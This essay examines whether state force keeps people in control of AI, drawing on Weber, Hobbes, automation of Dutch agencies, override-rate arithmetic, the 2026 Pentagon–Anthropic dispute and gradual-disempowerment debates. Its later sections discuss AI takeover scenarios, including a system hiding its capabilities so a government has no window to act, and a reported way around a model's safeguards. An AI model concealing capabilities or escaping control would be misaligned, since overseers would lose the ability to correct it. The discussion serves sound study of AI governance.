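# Does State Force Keep People in Control of AI, or Do States Drift Toward Automated Decisions?

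## The claim and how to test it

Governments use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who owes tax, who waits in jail for trial, who may stay in a country and, in war, which targets to strike. Older systems follow rules a programmer wrote, while many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) that learns patterns from data. The state backs these decisions with coercive power, meaning force or the threat of force. It can seize money, detain, deport, imprison and kill. Many people infer that whoever commands this power will keep final authority over AI. If a company's system goes wrong, a minister can order the data centre to close and send the police if the owner refuses.

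The inference relies on a familiar definition of the state. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined a state as a group of people that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber added that to stay in power, a ruler needs a staff that obeys and control over the means of administration, such as money, buildings and weapons. Feudal lords had to share power with vassals who paid for their own courts and soldiers, whereas modern officials own none of the money they pay out. A state therefore uses force through its administration, so finding out who is in charge requires looking at how that administration makes decisions.

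### Three claims in one

"People will stay in control" can mean at least three things:

- People in government can overrule an AI system.
- People in government do overrule it when it is wrong.
- The state stays answerable to citizens at large.

Any of these can be true while another is false. For example, a benefits office's computer system might compare a claim with tax and address records and draft a refusal, which a caseworker then signs. The caseworker has formal authority, the legal right to make the decision, and could reject the draft. Final authority, the ability to overrule every other decision-maker and have the ruling carried out, lies higher up, since a tribunal can reverse the caseworker and parliament can change the law that the tribunal applies. People can therefore overrule the system, but whether they do depends on what happens before the signature. The caseworker may read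 the file and be prepared to reject a bad draft, or the signature may be a rubber stamp, an approval the caseworker would have given whatever the system recommended. The claimant receives the same letter in both cases, but in the second the refusal is an automated decision, one whose content a computer system fixes, with or without a human signature.

Even if the caseworker catches every departure from the ministry's rules, the ministry may have written those rules to punish a region that voted against the government. People then control the machine, but very few of them do, an outcome known as power concentration. Conversely, a parliament can vote openly for a fixed fine that no official may alter. Nobody then overrules the computer in a particular case, but voters can still remove the parliament. Answerability is also most at stake in gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose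 influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their work in each.

Policymakers often give people the right to overrule an algorithm and assume they will use it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but rarely cite evidence for it. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot, and that the policies create a false sense of security. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed, since operators have caught machine errors in some settings. A law that gives caseworkers a veto provides only causal power over the system, while according to the paper an effective overseer also needs access to the relevant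 facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role.

### Why a superior signs without reading

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses an economic model to explain how someone can hold the right to decide without actually deciding. It distinguishes this right, called formal authority, from "real" authority, meaning effective control over decisions. "Effective authority" is a clearer name for this control, since the person who has it may not be the one who signs.

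In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows what any project is worth, and for each of them at least one would be a disaster. Both can put effort into finding out. If the superior learns the facts, they pick the project they like best, overruling the subordinate if necessary. Otherwise they accept the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse.

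Let p be the probability that the superior becomes informed and q the probability that the subordinate does. Let B be the value to the superior of their own favourite project, and a the fraction of B that they can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before the cost of effort, the superior expects to gain

pB + (1 − p)qaB.

The second term, (1 − p)q, is the share of decisions in which the superior rubber-stamps the subordinate's recommendation, which gives the subordinate effective authority. Here the caseworker is the superior and the system is the subordinate. If the system always has a recommendation (q = 1) and the caseworker has time to study one file in ten (p = 0.1), the system has effective authority over 90% of the decisions, even though the caseworker signs all of them.

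The formula also implies that each unit of p is worth B(1 − qa) to the superior. With q = 1 and a = 0.5, finding out the facts gains the caseworker half the value of a good decision. With a = 0.95, it gains only a twentieth. So the better the system, the less reason a sensible caseworker has to check it, even one who isn't lazy, and the more likely the remaining errors are to go uncaught. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also reduce checking. They observe that outside members of a thesis jury who do nothing until the thesis arrives usually have to accept it.

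Aghion and Tirole's model fits software imperfectly. The subordinate in the model is a person with a career, and much of their argument is about how to preserve that person's initiative. Software that recommends benefits decisions has no career, but its recommendations can still differ from what an informed caseworker would choose, because the people who specified it wanted to save money or because its records are out of date. The superior in the model also knows roughly how far to trust a proposal, but real officials may not. They may have automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, which would lead them to rubber-stamp more recommendations than the model predicts.

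Requiring a human signature does not solve the problem. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play around AI systems in operation, points out that a person can be necessary for every decision and still provide no meaningful oversight. A supervisor who watches the routine from outside and can step in may provide more.

### From the counter to the screen to the designer

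If the caseworker is not really deciding, someone else may be. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced where discretion went as two Dutch agencies computerised. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case.

Officials who awarded student grants once had a great deal of discretion. They knew most of their applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for their own education, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating each step forced the agency to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the decision and the officer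 could accept or reject it. Officers were still formally responsible, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers. Students now had to lodge a formal objection for their application to reach a person who could assess it. From the later 1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the form processors began to disappear as well.

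Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge could hear the case. Under the new system a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computer sends out a fixed fine. The law no longer lets a prosecutor lower the fine, even after learning that a road sign was missing.

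Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the systems. These designers turn a statute into a decision tree, decide what its vague terms mean and choose which databases to connect, and those choices govern every case. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. The court in effect overruled a machine, by correcting its rule rather than a single decision. When nobody corrects a faulty rule, the error repeats across thousands of cases, as in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically raised unlawful welfare debts.

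This matters for the caseworker because a person can shape every refusal without ever seeing a claimant. It also complicates the law. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, takes a narrower view of who counts. It does not treat designing or building a system as meaningful human involvement in the system's decisions, because that work happens long before any decision about a particular person.

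The move had benefits. A computer's decision cannot be influenced by the sight of an applicant arriving by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which full support from an expert system strongly improved the legal quality of decisions. Most of the errors in that research arose where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily, which is close to the caseworker's position. Politicians had approved the new regulations and the spending on computers, but they never explicitly debated whether the change was desirable. Careful checking by caseworkers would not repair that weakness in answerability.

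Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed if-then rules. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. The systems they describe also ran on rules that a lawyer could in principle read. When a model learns patterns from past cases, its designers choose the data and the target but may be unable to state the resulting rule.

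### What an override rate can and cannot show

Some agencies log each time a reviewer departs from the system's recommendation. Anyone with the log can calculate the override rate, the share of recommendations that human reviewers change. This rate sets an upper limit on how many errors the reviewers can have corrected, but it does not prove that they are rubber-stamping when it is low or in control when it is high.

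Suppose that a system is wrong in a share e of N cases and that reviewers change the decision in a share o. Each of the oN changes can correct at most one of the eN errors, so the reviewers correct at most a fraction o/e of the errors. (Where o is larger than e, the limit is simply 100%, which is uninformative.) For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 benefit decisions are wrong and reviewers change 100, then e is 10%, o is 1%, and o/e is 10%. Even if every change is right, at least 900 wrong decisions are still sent to claimants. Appeals may later correct some of the errors that the reviewers left in place.

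The ceiling assumes that reviewers override only wrong decisions. Suppose instead that they choose the 100 decisions to override at random and that each decision is a yes or no. On average they will correct 10 errors and spoil 90 sound decisions, which leaves 1,080 errors, 80 more than with no review. The override rate is 1% in both cases. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their response bias (how ready they are to call any output wrong). An override rate depends on both. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates alongside reviews of individual cases, since a high rate can also reflect poor oversight.

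A low rate does little harm where errors are rare. If 20 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers change none, 20 people receive a wrong letter. Unaided caseworkers may well have sent more. How serious those errors are depends on the power the state is using, because it can repay a wrongly withheld benefit but cannot reverse a killing.

The number that matters most is e, and agencies seldom know it, though an accident sometimes reveals it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-maltreatment hotline where some of the scores shown to staff had been miscalculated, and found that staff were less likely to follow those scores than sound ones. An agency can also plant errors on purpose. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit advice, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. The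 word "wrong" needs care when applied to a risk score, which is a number or category that predicts how likely a person is to reoffend, abscond, commit fraud or make an error. If a defendant scored at a 20% risk reoffends, that does not prove the score was mistaken.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, considers oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. To show that, an agency would have to compare its decisions with and without the reviewer, using an independent assessment of which ones were right.

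### What each kind of evidence can show

Laws are mostly evidence of whether people can overrule a system, while experiments and records are evidence of whether they do. History and official inquiries are better sources on answerability, about which the others reveal little.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| History | Whether rulers who needed fewer people became less answerable to them | Whether AI will follow the same pattern |
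| Experiments | Whether machine advice causes people to accept errors, since the experimenter knows the right answer | Whether officials with real caseloads behave the same way |
| Court studies | How often judges depart from a risk score, and how detention changes after its introduction | Whether the departures were wise, since nobody sees what a detained person would have done if free |
| Agency records | Override rates in daily work, across many thousands of cases | The error rate, unless someone audits the decisions |
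| Official inquiries | Who knew of a failure, who could have stopped it and why they did not | How common such failures are, since inquiries follow scandals |
| Laws and guidance | Who holds formal authority and what counts as a human decision | What officials do in practice |
| Cases of armed force | How people approve targets under time pressure, and whether a state can compel its AI suppliers | Much of the detail, which governments keep secret |

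## The argument that force keeps people in charge

The inference from state force to human control has several steps, and any of them could fail:

- Force settles disputes over who has authority.
- States hold most of the force.
- People command states.
- Those people will not tolerate a rival.
- Therefore people will keep final authority over AI.

The argument does not need rulers to be wise or good. They only have to want to keep ruling.

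### Hobbes's sovereign

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes worked out most of these steps in *Leviathan* (1651). He started from the observation that people are roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Nobody is safe alone. People could promise to leave each other in peace, but Hobbes thought that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His remedy was for everyone to give their strength to one person or assembly, the sovereign, who could then frighten people into keeping their promises. The sovereign would judge disputes, raise money, choose ministers and decide on war. Hobbes thought command of the armed forces was enough to make someone sovereign.

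Hobbes also argued that a sovereign cannot tolerate a rival, because a state risks civil war when two authorities can each command the same subjects. His examples include an archbishop backed by the pope, barons whom an earlier king had strengthened, and Julius Caesar, who won the affection of his army and used it to master the Senate. Hobbes distrusted corporations too, and called them "lesser Common-wealths in the bowels of a greater". In his view, subjects could not defy the sovereign by appealing to their property rights, which held only against other subjects, or to their conscience, because the law was the public conscience and overrode private judgement. An AI company that refuses a government's demand on grounds of conscience would have worried him for all these reasons.

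### Thompson and Smith

Two American writers revived the argument in March 2026, after the Pentagon moved to blacklist the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson called international law "fake" because no body has the force to impose it on states, so in practice the strongest state decides who has broken it. He then took up a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nuclear weapons change what other states dare to do, and Thompson wrote that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI is as important as nuclear weapons, he argued, a company that builds it and sets terms for its use is building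 a power base that could rival the US military. He saw two options: Anthropic could accept a subservient position, or the government could destroy the company or remove Amodei. In his view, no state would allow the growth of an "independent power structure" that openly sought independence from it.

The economics writer Noah Smith agreed in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026), but started from Weber's definition of a state by its monopoly of force. If a private militia can defeat the army, the government can no longer make laws or protect anyone. American law therefore lets a citizen own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. One nuclear bomb would not defeat the US military, but its owner could destroy any city they chose. Since people in the AI industry expect their systems to become at least that powerful, Smith argued, a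 company that demands full control over them is in effect asking for a private nuclear weapon. He argued that if a few companies controlled superintelligent AI, their heads would be warlords and governments would be "legacy" organisations beneath them. Smith, a friend of Amodei's, saw only two choices for Anthropic, and recommended that it submit to the state's monopoly of force rather than try to overthrow the state.

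Thompson and Smith were predicting what governments will do if AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect. Thompson wrote that current models were obviously not yet powerful enough to rival the US military.

### Prediction and approval

Some readers took Thompson to be defending the government. In an interview on the technology talk show TBPN, he said that the essay was "not a normative article" and that he should have made this clear. When he called an independent AI company intolerable, he meant intolerable "to those with power", not to himself. He shared Anthropic's concern about surveillance and wanted Congress to pass a law on it. He complained that people in AI had failed to think about "a world of guns".

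Thompson also stated a preference in the essay. He would rather the US government held such power than Amodei, and by the government he meant an elected president and Congress. He quoted the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, who had made the democratic case that voters can remove politicians but not corporate executives. Thompson agreed with Luckey but called his own argument "much more basic and brutal", since it would also apply to a dictatorship.

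The podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) answered the charge that Anthropic had been naive to resist. He accepted that powerful actors may well behave as Thompson predicts, but objected that the essay moves from describing this behaviour to telling people to accept it. An unlawful act does not become acceptable because it was predictable. Wiblin also doubted that resistance was pointless, because the United States is still mostly governed by law, legal analysts gave Anthropic a good chance in court, and a victory would help protect the whole industry from similar pressure. On this view, resistance was risky but not necessarily foolish.

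Wiblin's reply matters to anyone deciding how to respond to the prediction, though it doesn't refute it. If enough companies, judges and voters refuse to treat coercion as inevitable, the government may find its drawbacks too great, and the prediction may then turn out to be wrong.

### What force settles

Thompson told TBPN that he pays his taxes because someone with a gun would eventually come to his house and take him to jail if he didn't. Force does back tax law, but most disputes about authority end long before anyone is arrested. Even Hobbes let subjects sue the sovereign over a debt, a piece of land or a penalty when the sovereign relied on an existing law, though the sovereign appointed the judges. Subjects could not sue when the sovereign relied on power alone.

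Force depends on the obedience of soldiers and police, at least until machines can replace them. A defender of the argument can reply that a court's ruling counts only while armed people are willing to carry it out. But those people also have to decide whose orders to follow, and a general who obeys a court against a president settles the dispute without using force.

Force also has little to do with who shapes an ordinary decision. When the caseworker in the benefits office signs the computer's draft refusal, the decision is the one the computer proposed, though nobody has challenged the minister's authority. The minister would easily win if someone did. The state's monopoly of force gives the minister final authority over the benefits system, but the computer may have effective authority over thousands of refusals.

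### Could an AI defeat the force meant to restrain it?

For now, governments can stop an AI company, because it has offices, bank accounts and staff that the police can find. In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a company statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*.

The software is harder to seize. Thompson pointed out on TBPN that inspectors can track and intercept the material for nuclear bombs, whereas an AI model is a set of numbers that anyone with access can copy. Nuclear weapons also began as a government programme, whereas private companies hold most of the AI and states hold little, despite having most of the guns. AI developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which they can recover only by selling to everyone, so the government is a small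 customer.

The difficulty grows if AI becomes strong enough to fight back. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Two of the premises are that recent progress is fast enough to make it practically possible to build AI capable of this by then, and that people will build it if they can, because of incentives and the difficulty of coordinating. If Dung is right about both, the state's superiority in force is temporary.

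Thompson and Smith rely on AI's strength to explain why governments will step in, but the same strength makes stepping in harder. A government needs to act after it has recognised the threat and before the threat can defeat it. Suppose that an AI system's military strength doubles every T months, and that the strength at which it could defeat the government is k times the strength at which the government takes fright. The government then has

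T log₂ k

months in which it has both the motive and the means to act. If T is six and k is four, it has a year. If T is one, it has two months, which is less time than many laws take to pass. And if k is 1 or less, perhaps because the system has hidden what it can do, there is no such period at all. Nobody knows these numbers, and strength in war is not a single quantity. But the argument needs the period to be long enough for a government to use, and neither Thompson nor Smith shows that it will be.

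Nationalising the AI would not solve the problem. If a defence agency's system could defeat the army, whoever directed the system could ignore the president and Congress.

One answer is that governments would have AI of their own. Thompson wrote that the best defence against AI will be AI, and so favoured spreading it widely through open-source models. This might work if progress is slow enough that no new system can overpower all the existing ones together. But the force restraining AI would then itself be AI, so the argument would depend on people being able to control the AI on their own side.

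Smith's essay sets aside the possibility that people can't control AI. The warlords he describes arise only "if artificial superintelligence does not become fully autonomous", so the choice between submitting to the government and overthrowing it belongs to Amodei, whom the police can arrest. Hobbes expected people to obey whoever can protect them, and held that their duty to a sovereign ends when the sovereign no longer can. If an AI system protected people better than their government did, his reasoning would give them grounds to obey the system.

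### Which people command the state

"People command states" could mean that a president does, or that citizens do. Thompson wanted Anthropic to leave decisions about military use to "Congress and the President". The technology writer John Gruber (2026) replied that Congress had played no part in the affair. He noted that the administration was even calling the Defense Department the Department of War, although only Congress can change its legal name. Public opinion had played no part either. In a poll Wiblin cites, nearly twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to be able to limit what the military does with their products as wanted to leave the military free to decide.

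Thompson answered this kind of objection on TBPN, saying that people who want Amodei to decide because they think Congress will never act should admit that they are giving up on the democratic process. This is a fair argument against putting a company executive in charge, but it does not show that elected representatives are in charge now.

Commenters in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment argued over how much citizens could do even if they agreed. One proposed that humanity has control, in the strongest sense, if whatever everyone chooses will happen. The commenter thought weaker versions were already false. A majority in a liberal democracy could not reliably make a company turn off a data centre and stop running a given AI model, because legal protections and procedures would stand in their way. Even a supermajority probably couldn't, and certainly not quickly. On this view,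 AI did not cause the problem, since companies already ignored laws and a few people already held most of the power.

Another commenter replied that a supermajority could do this fairly reliably if it cared enough. Members of Congress would have a reason to vote with their constituents and could pass a law. The president would probably agree, and the law might work even without the president. The commenter granted that a supermajority with few powerful people in it could fail, but said this would show only that power is uneven among humans, not that humans as a whole have lost it. The first commenter answered that leaders often do not share the public's preferences, partly because power is so uneven, and that power could shift quickly towards superintelligent AI.

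The reply is convincing about what a determined supermajority could achieve eventually, but it does not answer the point about speed, which matters most if a model is doing harm now. It also does not show what an ordinary majority could do if the people in power disagreed with it. Citizens may have more influence before a data centre is built. The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed building one in their own area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. The article calls local permission one of the last forms of leverage citizens have, though a company that one town turns away can try another.

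A more radical doubt is whether anyone commands a state at all. Blake Smith, reviewing David Runciman's *The Handover*, reports Runciman's view that states and corporations are themselves long-lived, non-human "artificial intelligences", and that Hobbes already thought of the state this way. Runciman still expects these institutions to be the best means of restraining AI. If he is right, a state might keep control of AI without any particular person intending it, but people would not necessarily be in control.

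### Machines that are not rivals

The threats on Hobbes's list are all people or organisations with aims of their own, as are Smith's warlords and Thompson's company "expressly seeking to assert independence". A computer system that drafts benefit refusals has no such aims. The ministry bought it, pays for it and can replace it, so the minister has no rival to suppress.

Such a system is more like one of the sovereign's counsellors. Hobbes gave the sovereign the right to choose all counsellors, ministers and officers, and assumed that this kept them subordinate. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can end up with effective authority if the superior has no time to check the advice. Force does not prevent this and may make the results worse, because the police will enforce a mistaken tax debt as readily as a correct one.

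Fear of rivals can even lead a state to rely more on machines. Thompson expects America's adversaries to develop weapons that fight autonomously, and concludes that the United States will have to move in the same direction. A government that follows this advice keeps its power over its companies and may hold off its enemies, but its officers make fewer of the decisions to use force.

It may also become hard to tell whether an AI company is the state's rival or its servant. A column quoted by New Savanna (2026) describes two ways the struggle between the government and AI companies could end. The first is nationalisation in all but name, and the second is a de facto corporate takeover of the government, or at least a symbiosis with companies that are too big to fail. Officials who depend on a company for their daily work may still see it as a supplier long after they can no longer refuse it.

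### Noticing a problem and wanting to act

Even if a government can overrule a machine, someone has to see a reason to do so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic that people will, because a gradual loss of influence leaves time to understand what is happening and respond as problems emerge. AI itself can help, unless it is severely misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict badly with those of the people it serves. By contrast, once a hostile AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AIs or people will be resisting.

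This is a good reason not to treat every loss of influence as final. But time to respond helps only if the harm is visible and those with power care about it. The caseworker's minister may see faster decisions and lower costs, while the wrongly refused claimants are scattered across the country and unaware of one another. Asking another AI whether to trust AI doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then check that AI's advice.

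Smith's own essay gives grounds for pessimism, because the states he expects to seize control of superintelligence are, by his account, ignoring a more immediate threat to their monopoly of force. He thinks that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are becoming weapons that anyone can use, and that an angry teenager might one day use one to obtain a deadly virus. Yet governments have not regulated agents as weapons. Smith suspects this is because nobody has yet used them to commit an atrocity, just as few people saw airliners as weapons before the 11 September 2001 attacks. He also compares agents to cars, which governments allow despite the danger because banning them would devastate the economy.

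The government's actions against Anthropic are weak evidence that it would do better. Wiblin argues that if officials believed companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, they would deal with the whole industry, ask Congress for legislation, guard against designs leaking to China and try to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead they punished one company in a contract dispute. The government justified the June suspension by saying it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 21* that Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to find security flaws in code, which other companies' models do every day. If Anthropic was right, the government was able and willing to act, but it acted on a danger that was not specific to Fable.

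### What the argument would establish

If every premise held, the argument would show that people in government can overrule an AI system, which is the first of the three claims about human control. It would be strongest for a company's system that a government regards as a threat.

The argument would not establish that officials actually overrule AI when it is wrong, because a ruler who can dismiss any adviser may still follow bad advice. It also would not show that the state stays answerable to its citizens, since a single ruler with an obedient army of machines would satisfy every premise. Hobbes recognized this lack of accountability and did not think it a flaw. His sovereign makes no contract with the people and so cannot break one, and subjects may never justly punish whoever holds the office.

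## The argument that states drift away from people

Every government so far has needed large numbers of people to pay for it, staff it and fight for it, and those people could withhold their help. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need has helped to keep states acting in their citizens' interests, and that AI could remove it. They make parallel arguments about the economy and culture, and expect losses of human influence in each area to worsen those in the others.

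States could drift away from people without anyone losing a fight. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the argument by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI systems that follow human directions and deceive no one. The argument could therefore be right even if a government would win any confrontation with an AI company, as Thompson and Smith expect.

### Voting and being needed

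Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit control over a state. People exercise explicit control through mechanisms designed for that purpose, above all voting. They have implicit control because the state needs them to function.

Suppose a minister orders a benefits office to refuse every claim from one region. Voters have explicit control because they can remove the minister at the next election. But the minister also needs caseworkers to send the refusals, and some may object, resign or leak the order to a newspaper. Their reluctance is a safeguard, though no constitution lists it as one. If software sends the refusals instead, that safeguard disappears without any change in the law.

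People have implicit control over the state through three channels, one of which is tax revenue. Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages and what people buy with them, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI produces most of the wealth, a government can tax the owners of the AI instead.

A simple calculation shows how much leverage people could lose. Suppose that workers strike for a reform. Let s be the share of tax revenue that depends on their work, and c the cost of the reform as a share of revenue. A government that cared only about money would give in if

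c < s.

The strikers could win a reform that cost up to 80% of revenue if s were 0.8, but only up to 5% if s were 0.05, even if just as many people went on strike. The formula covers only the leverage strikers have because the government needs them. Real governments also care about votes, reputation and sometimes justice, which it leaves out.

States also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or desert a government that orders them to. A ruler who plans repression has to guess how many will obey. A state that relies on armed drones and surveillance software in place of some soldiers and police needs the consent of far fewer people to use force.

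The third channel is the legal system, in which people write, interpret and apply the rules. Kulveit and colleagues, quoted in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that politicians may come to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Politicians would keep their formal authority but lose effective authority to the systems advising them. Lower-level officials would also lose the chance to soften a harsh rule, as happened to Dutch prosecutors when cameras and fixed fines took over speeding cases.

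### Do states serve people because they need them?

The argument assumes that states serve people reasonably well today, partly because states need them. 80,000 Hours grants that states wage wars and allow harmful pollution, but notes that on the whole the human population has grown and people have become richer and live longer.

It is less clear how much of people's influence over the state comes from being needed. If voting, courts and moral convictions explain most of it, people could stop working without losing much influence. Retired people are an encouraging example, since they vote and many democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare. But those democracies still depend on the work of retired people's children, who expect to retire too. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when it needs hardly any of them.

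One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their people, and thought this would hold only while the economy depends on them. That explanation is plausible, but the observation alone doesn't establish it, because few rulers have wanted to kill most of their subjects anyway. Governments that stopped needing a particular group, such as those that replaced taxes with oil money, would provide better evidence.

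### Can AI replace the people a state needs?

Most documented cases of automated government involve far simpler systems than those now available. The Dutch student grant computer followed fixed rules, and officials usually decide how to act on a risk score. An AI agent of late 2026 can take an instruction in ordinary language, search records, write and run its own software, draft a decision and answer the claimant's objection. Several agents can divide a large job.

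Agents can therefore do much of the work of caseworkers and of the system designers to whom Bovens and Zouridis traced discretion. Agents can also check each other's work. They may handle an unusual claim better than a fixed rule would, which gives a busy caseworker even less reason to check them. The older cases are a reasonable guide to how officials treat a machine's advice, but they provide little evidence about how many officials a state will need.

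*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that AI able to do people's work would not necessarily take their income, because people will own the AI. The profits will go to people, who can have AI invest the money. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds. On this view, wealth might become very concentrated, but humans as a whole would still have it.

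Jan Kulveit replied that property and redistribution both depend on state enforcement, so people would rely more on the state just as it came to rely less on them. The essay's author asked why this was new, since wages also depend on the state. Another participant, answering for Kulveit, said that people who lose their savings can still earn a living if someone needs their work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

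I think this answer succeeds as far as most citizens are concerned.

Workers can stop working, but people who live on dividends or state payments have nothing comparable to withhold. The objection shows that humans could stay rich on average, but not that ordinary citizens would keep their leverage over the state.

### Three reasons to automate

A state might be able to replace people and decline to do so. Kulveit and colleagues give three incentives that push the other way:

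- **Rivalry between states.** A government that keeps slower human decision-makers risks falling behind rivals that do not, in war and in economic growth.
- **Administrative efficiency.** Software can process claims, taxes and permits faster and more cheaply than officials can, and often more consistently.
- **Tighter control.** AI can help a government to monitor its citizens, predict what they will do and enforce its rules on them.

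Each step in this drift can look sensible. In 80,000 Hours' account, the first politicians to use AI advisers win elections and keep voters happy, so their competitors copy them. Officials find only later that they no longer understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process in a world where AI is as capable as people. Once machines set the pace, deliberation looks like a drawback, and institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck "rationally optimize it away".

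*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the pressure would be strong enough, because governments can regulate companies, only a few states and companies lead in AI, and truthful AI could help them reach agreements. The essay calls for concrete examples of strong incentives to do something that harms people, such as no longer growing food. In the paper's discussion thread, a defender of the argument replied that when AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for humans to hold one is destroying itself.

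Both sides are too general, because the pressure to automate depends on what the state is doing. An air force that waits for human approval may lose aircraft to an enemy that acts without it. A benefits office can take a week longer to decide a claim without exposing the country to conquest. The pressure there comes from tight budgets and long queues, which a parliament can relieve with more funding. Rivalry is therefore a good reason to expect automation in the armed forces, but a much weaker one in welfare, where a government that automates is mostly choosing to save money.

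Keeping an off switch would not remove the pressure. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) lists routes by which people could lose influence over AI that they can still turn off. Turning it off might do too much harm, keeping a human veto might put those who keep it at a competitive disadvantage, or people might never coordinate well enough. The first problem would arise in a ministry that had dismissed its caseworkers, because if the minister switched the system off, nobody would be there to pay pensions.

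### Will politicians see the harm and stop it?

Voting would still exist in such a state, and a critic in the paper's discussion thread expected it to matter. The critic agreed that society's good behaviour probably relies on human work, but thought the likely result was power concentration, or a takeover by plainly misaligned AI, rather than the disempowerment of everyone. The critic expected developers to be able to stop AI from telling egregious lies or tampering with measurements. The critic also expected that no powerful society would give AI strong rights, especially property rights, before it was fairly confident of the AI's values, and that no state would end up in a conflict where risking humanity's destruction looked like a good idea. If so, politicians would know what the state's AI was doing to people, even if they could not understand how it worked, and would replace a system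 that had obviously bad results.

Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's authors, thought that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these conditions fully breaking down:

- **Lies.** Douglas agreed that developers could probably prevent egregious ones, but expected much of the harm to come from ruthless optimisation and from manipulation that is technically truthful.
- **Rights.** AI might have none in law, but competition would still push people to let it make decisions.
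- **War.** The prospect of war could create bad incentives even if no war broke out.

Douglas replied that some politicians already leave harmful systems in place, partly because of the incentives they face within their parties, between parties and between states. The mechanisms that keep countries friendly to their citizens seemed to Douglas "pretty fragile and contingent". Competition also limits what anyone can do alone. A chief executive who notices that the company is doing harm can shut down a department, but cannot stop every rival from causing the same harm.

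The critic was not persuaded and asked for a plausible story in which each step makes sense. If people were starving while the state built gold statues to AI gods, the critic asked, what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end it? Douglas's replies do not supply such a story, but they are more convincing about harms that are hard to see. A tax office that answers fewer complaints each year, or a tribunal that sides with the government slightly more often, is unlikely to decide an election. Voters may also become easier to mislead if, as 80,000 Hours expects, media companies use AI to make addictive content that can shape political outcomes.

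People can also protest, strike and riot. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as a passive recipient of AI. In Jedlička's view, their account is technologically deterministic, meaning it assumes that technology develops more or less on its own and society adapts. It includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. Past technological upheavals provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI.

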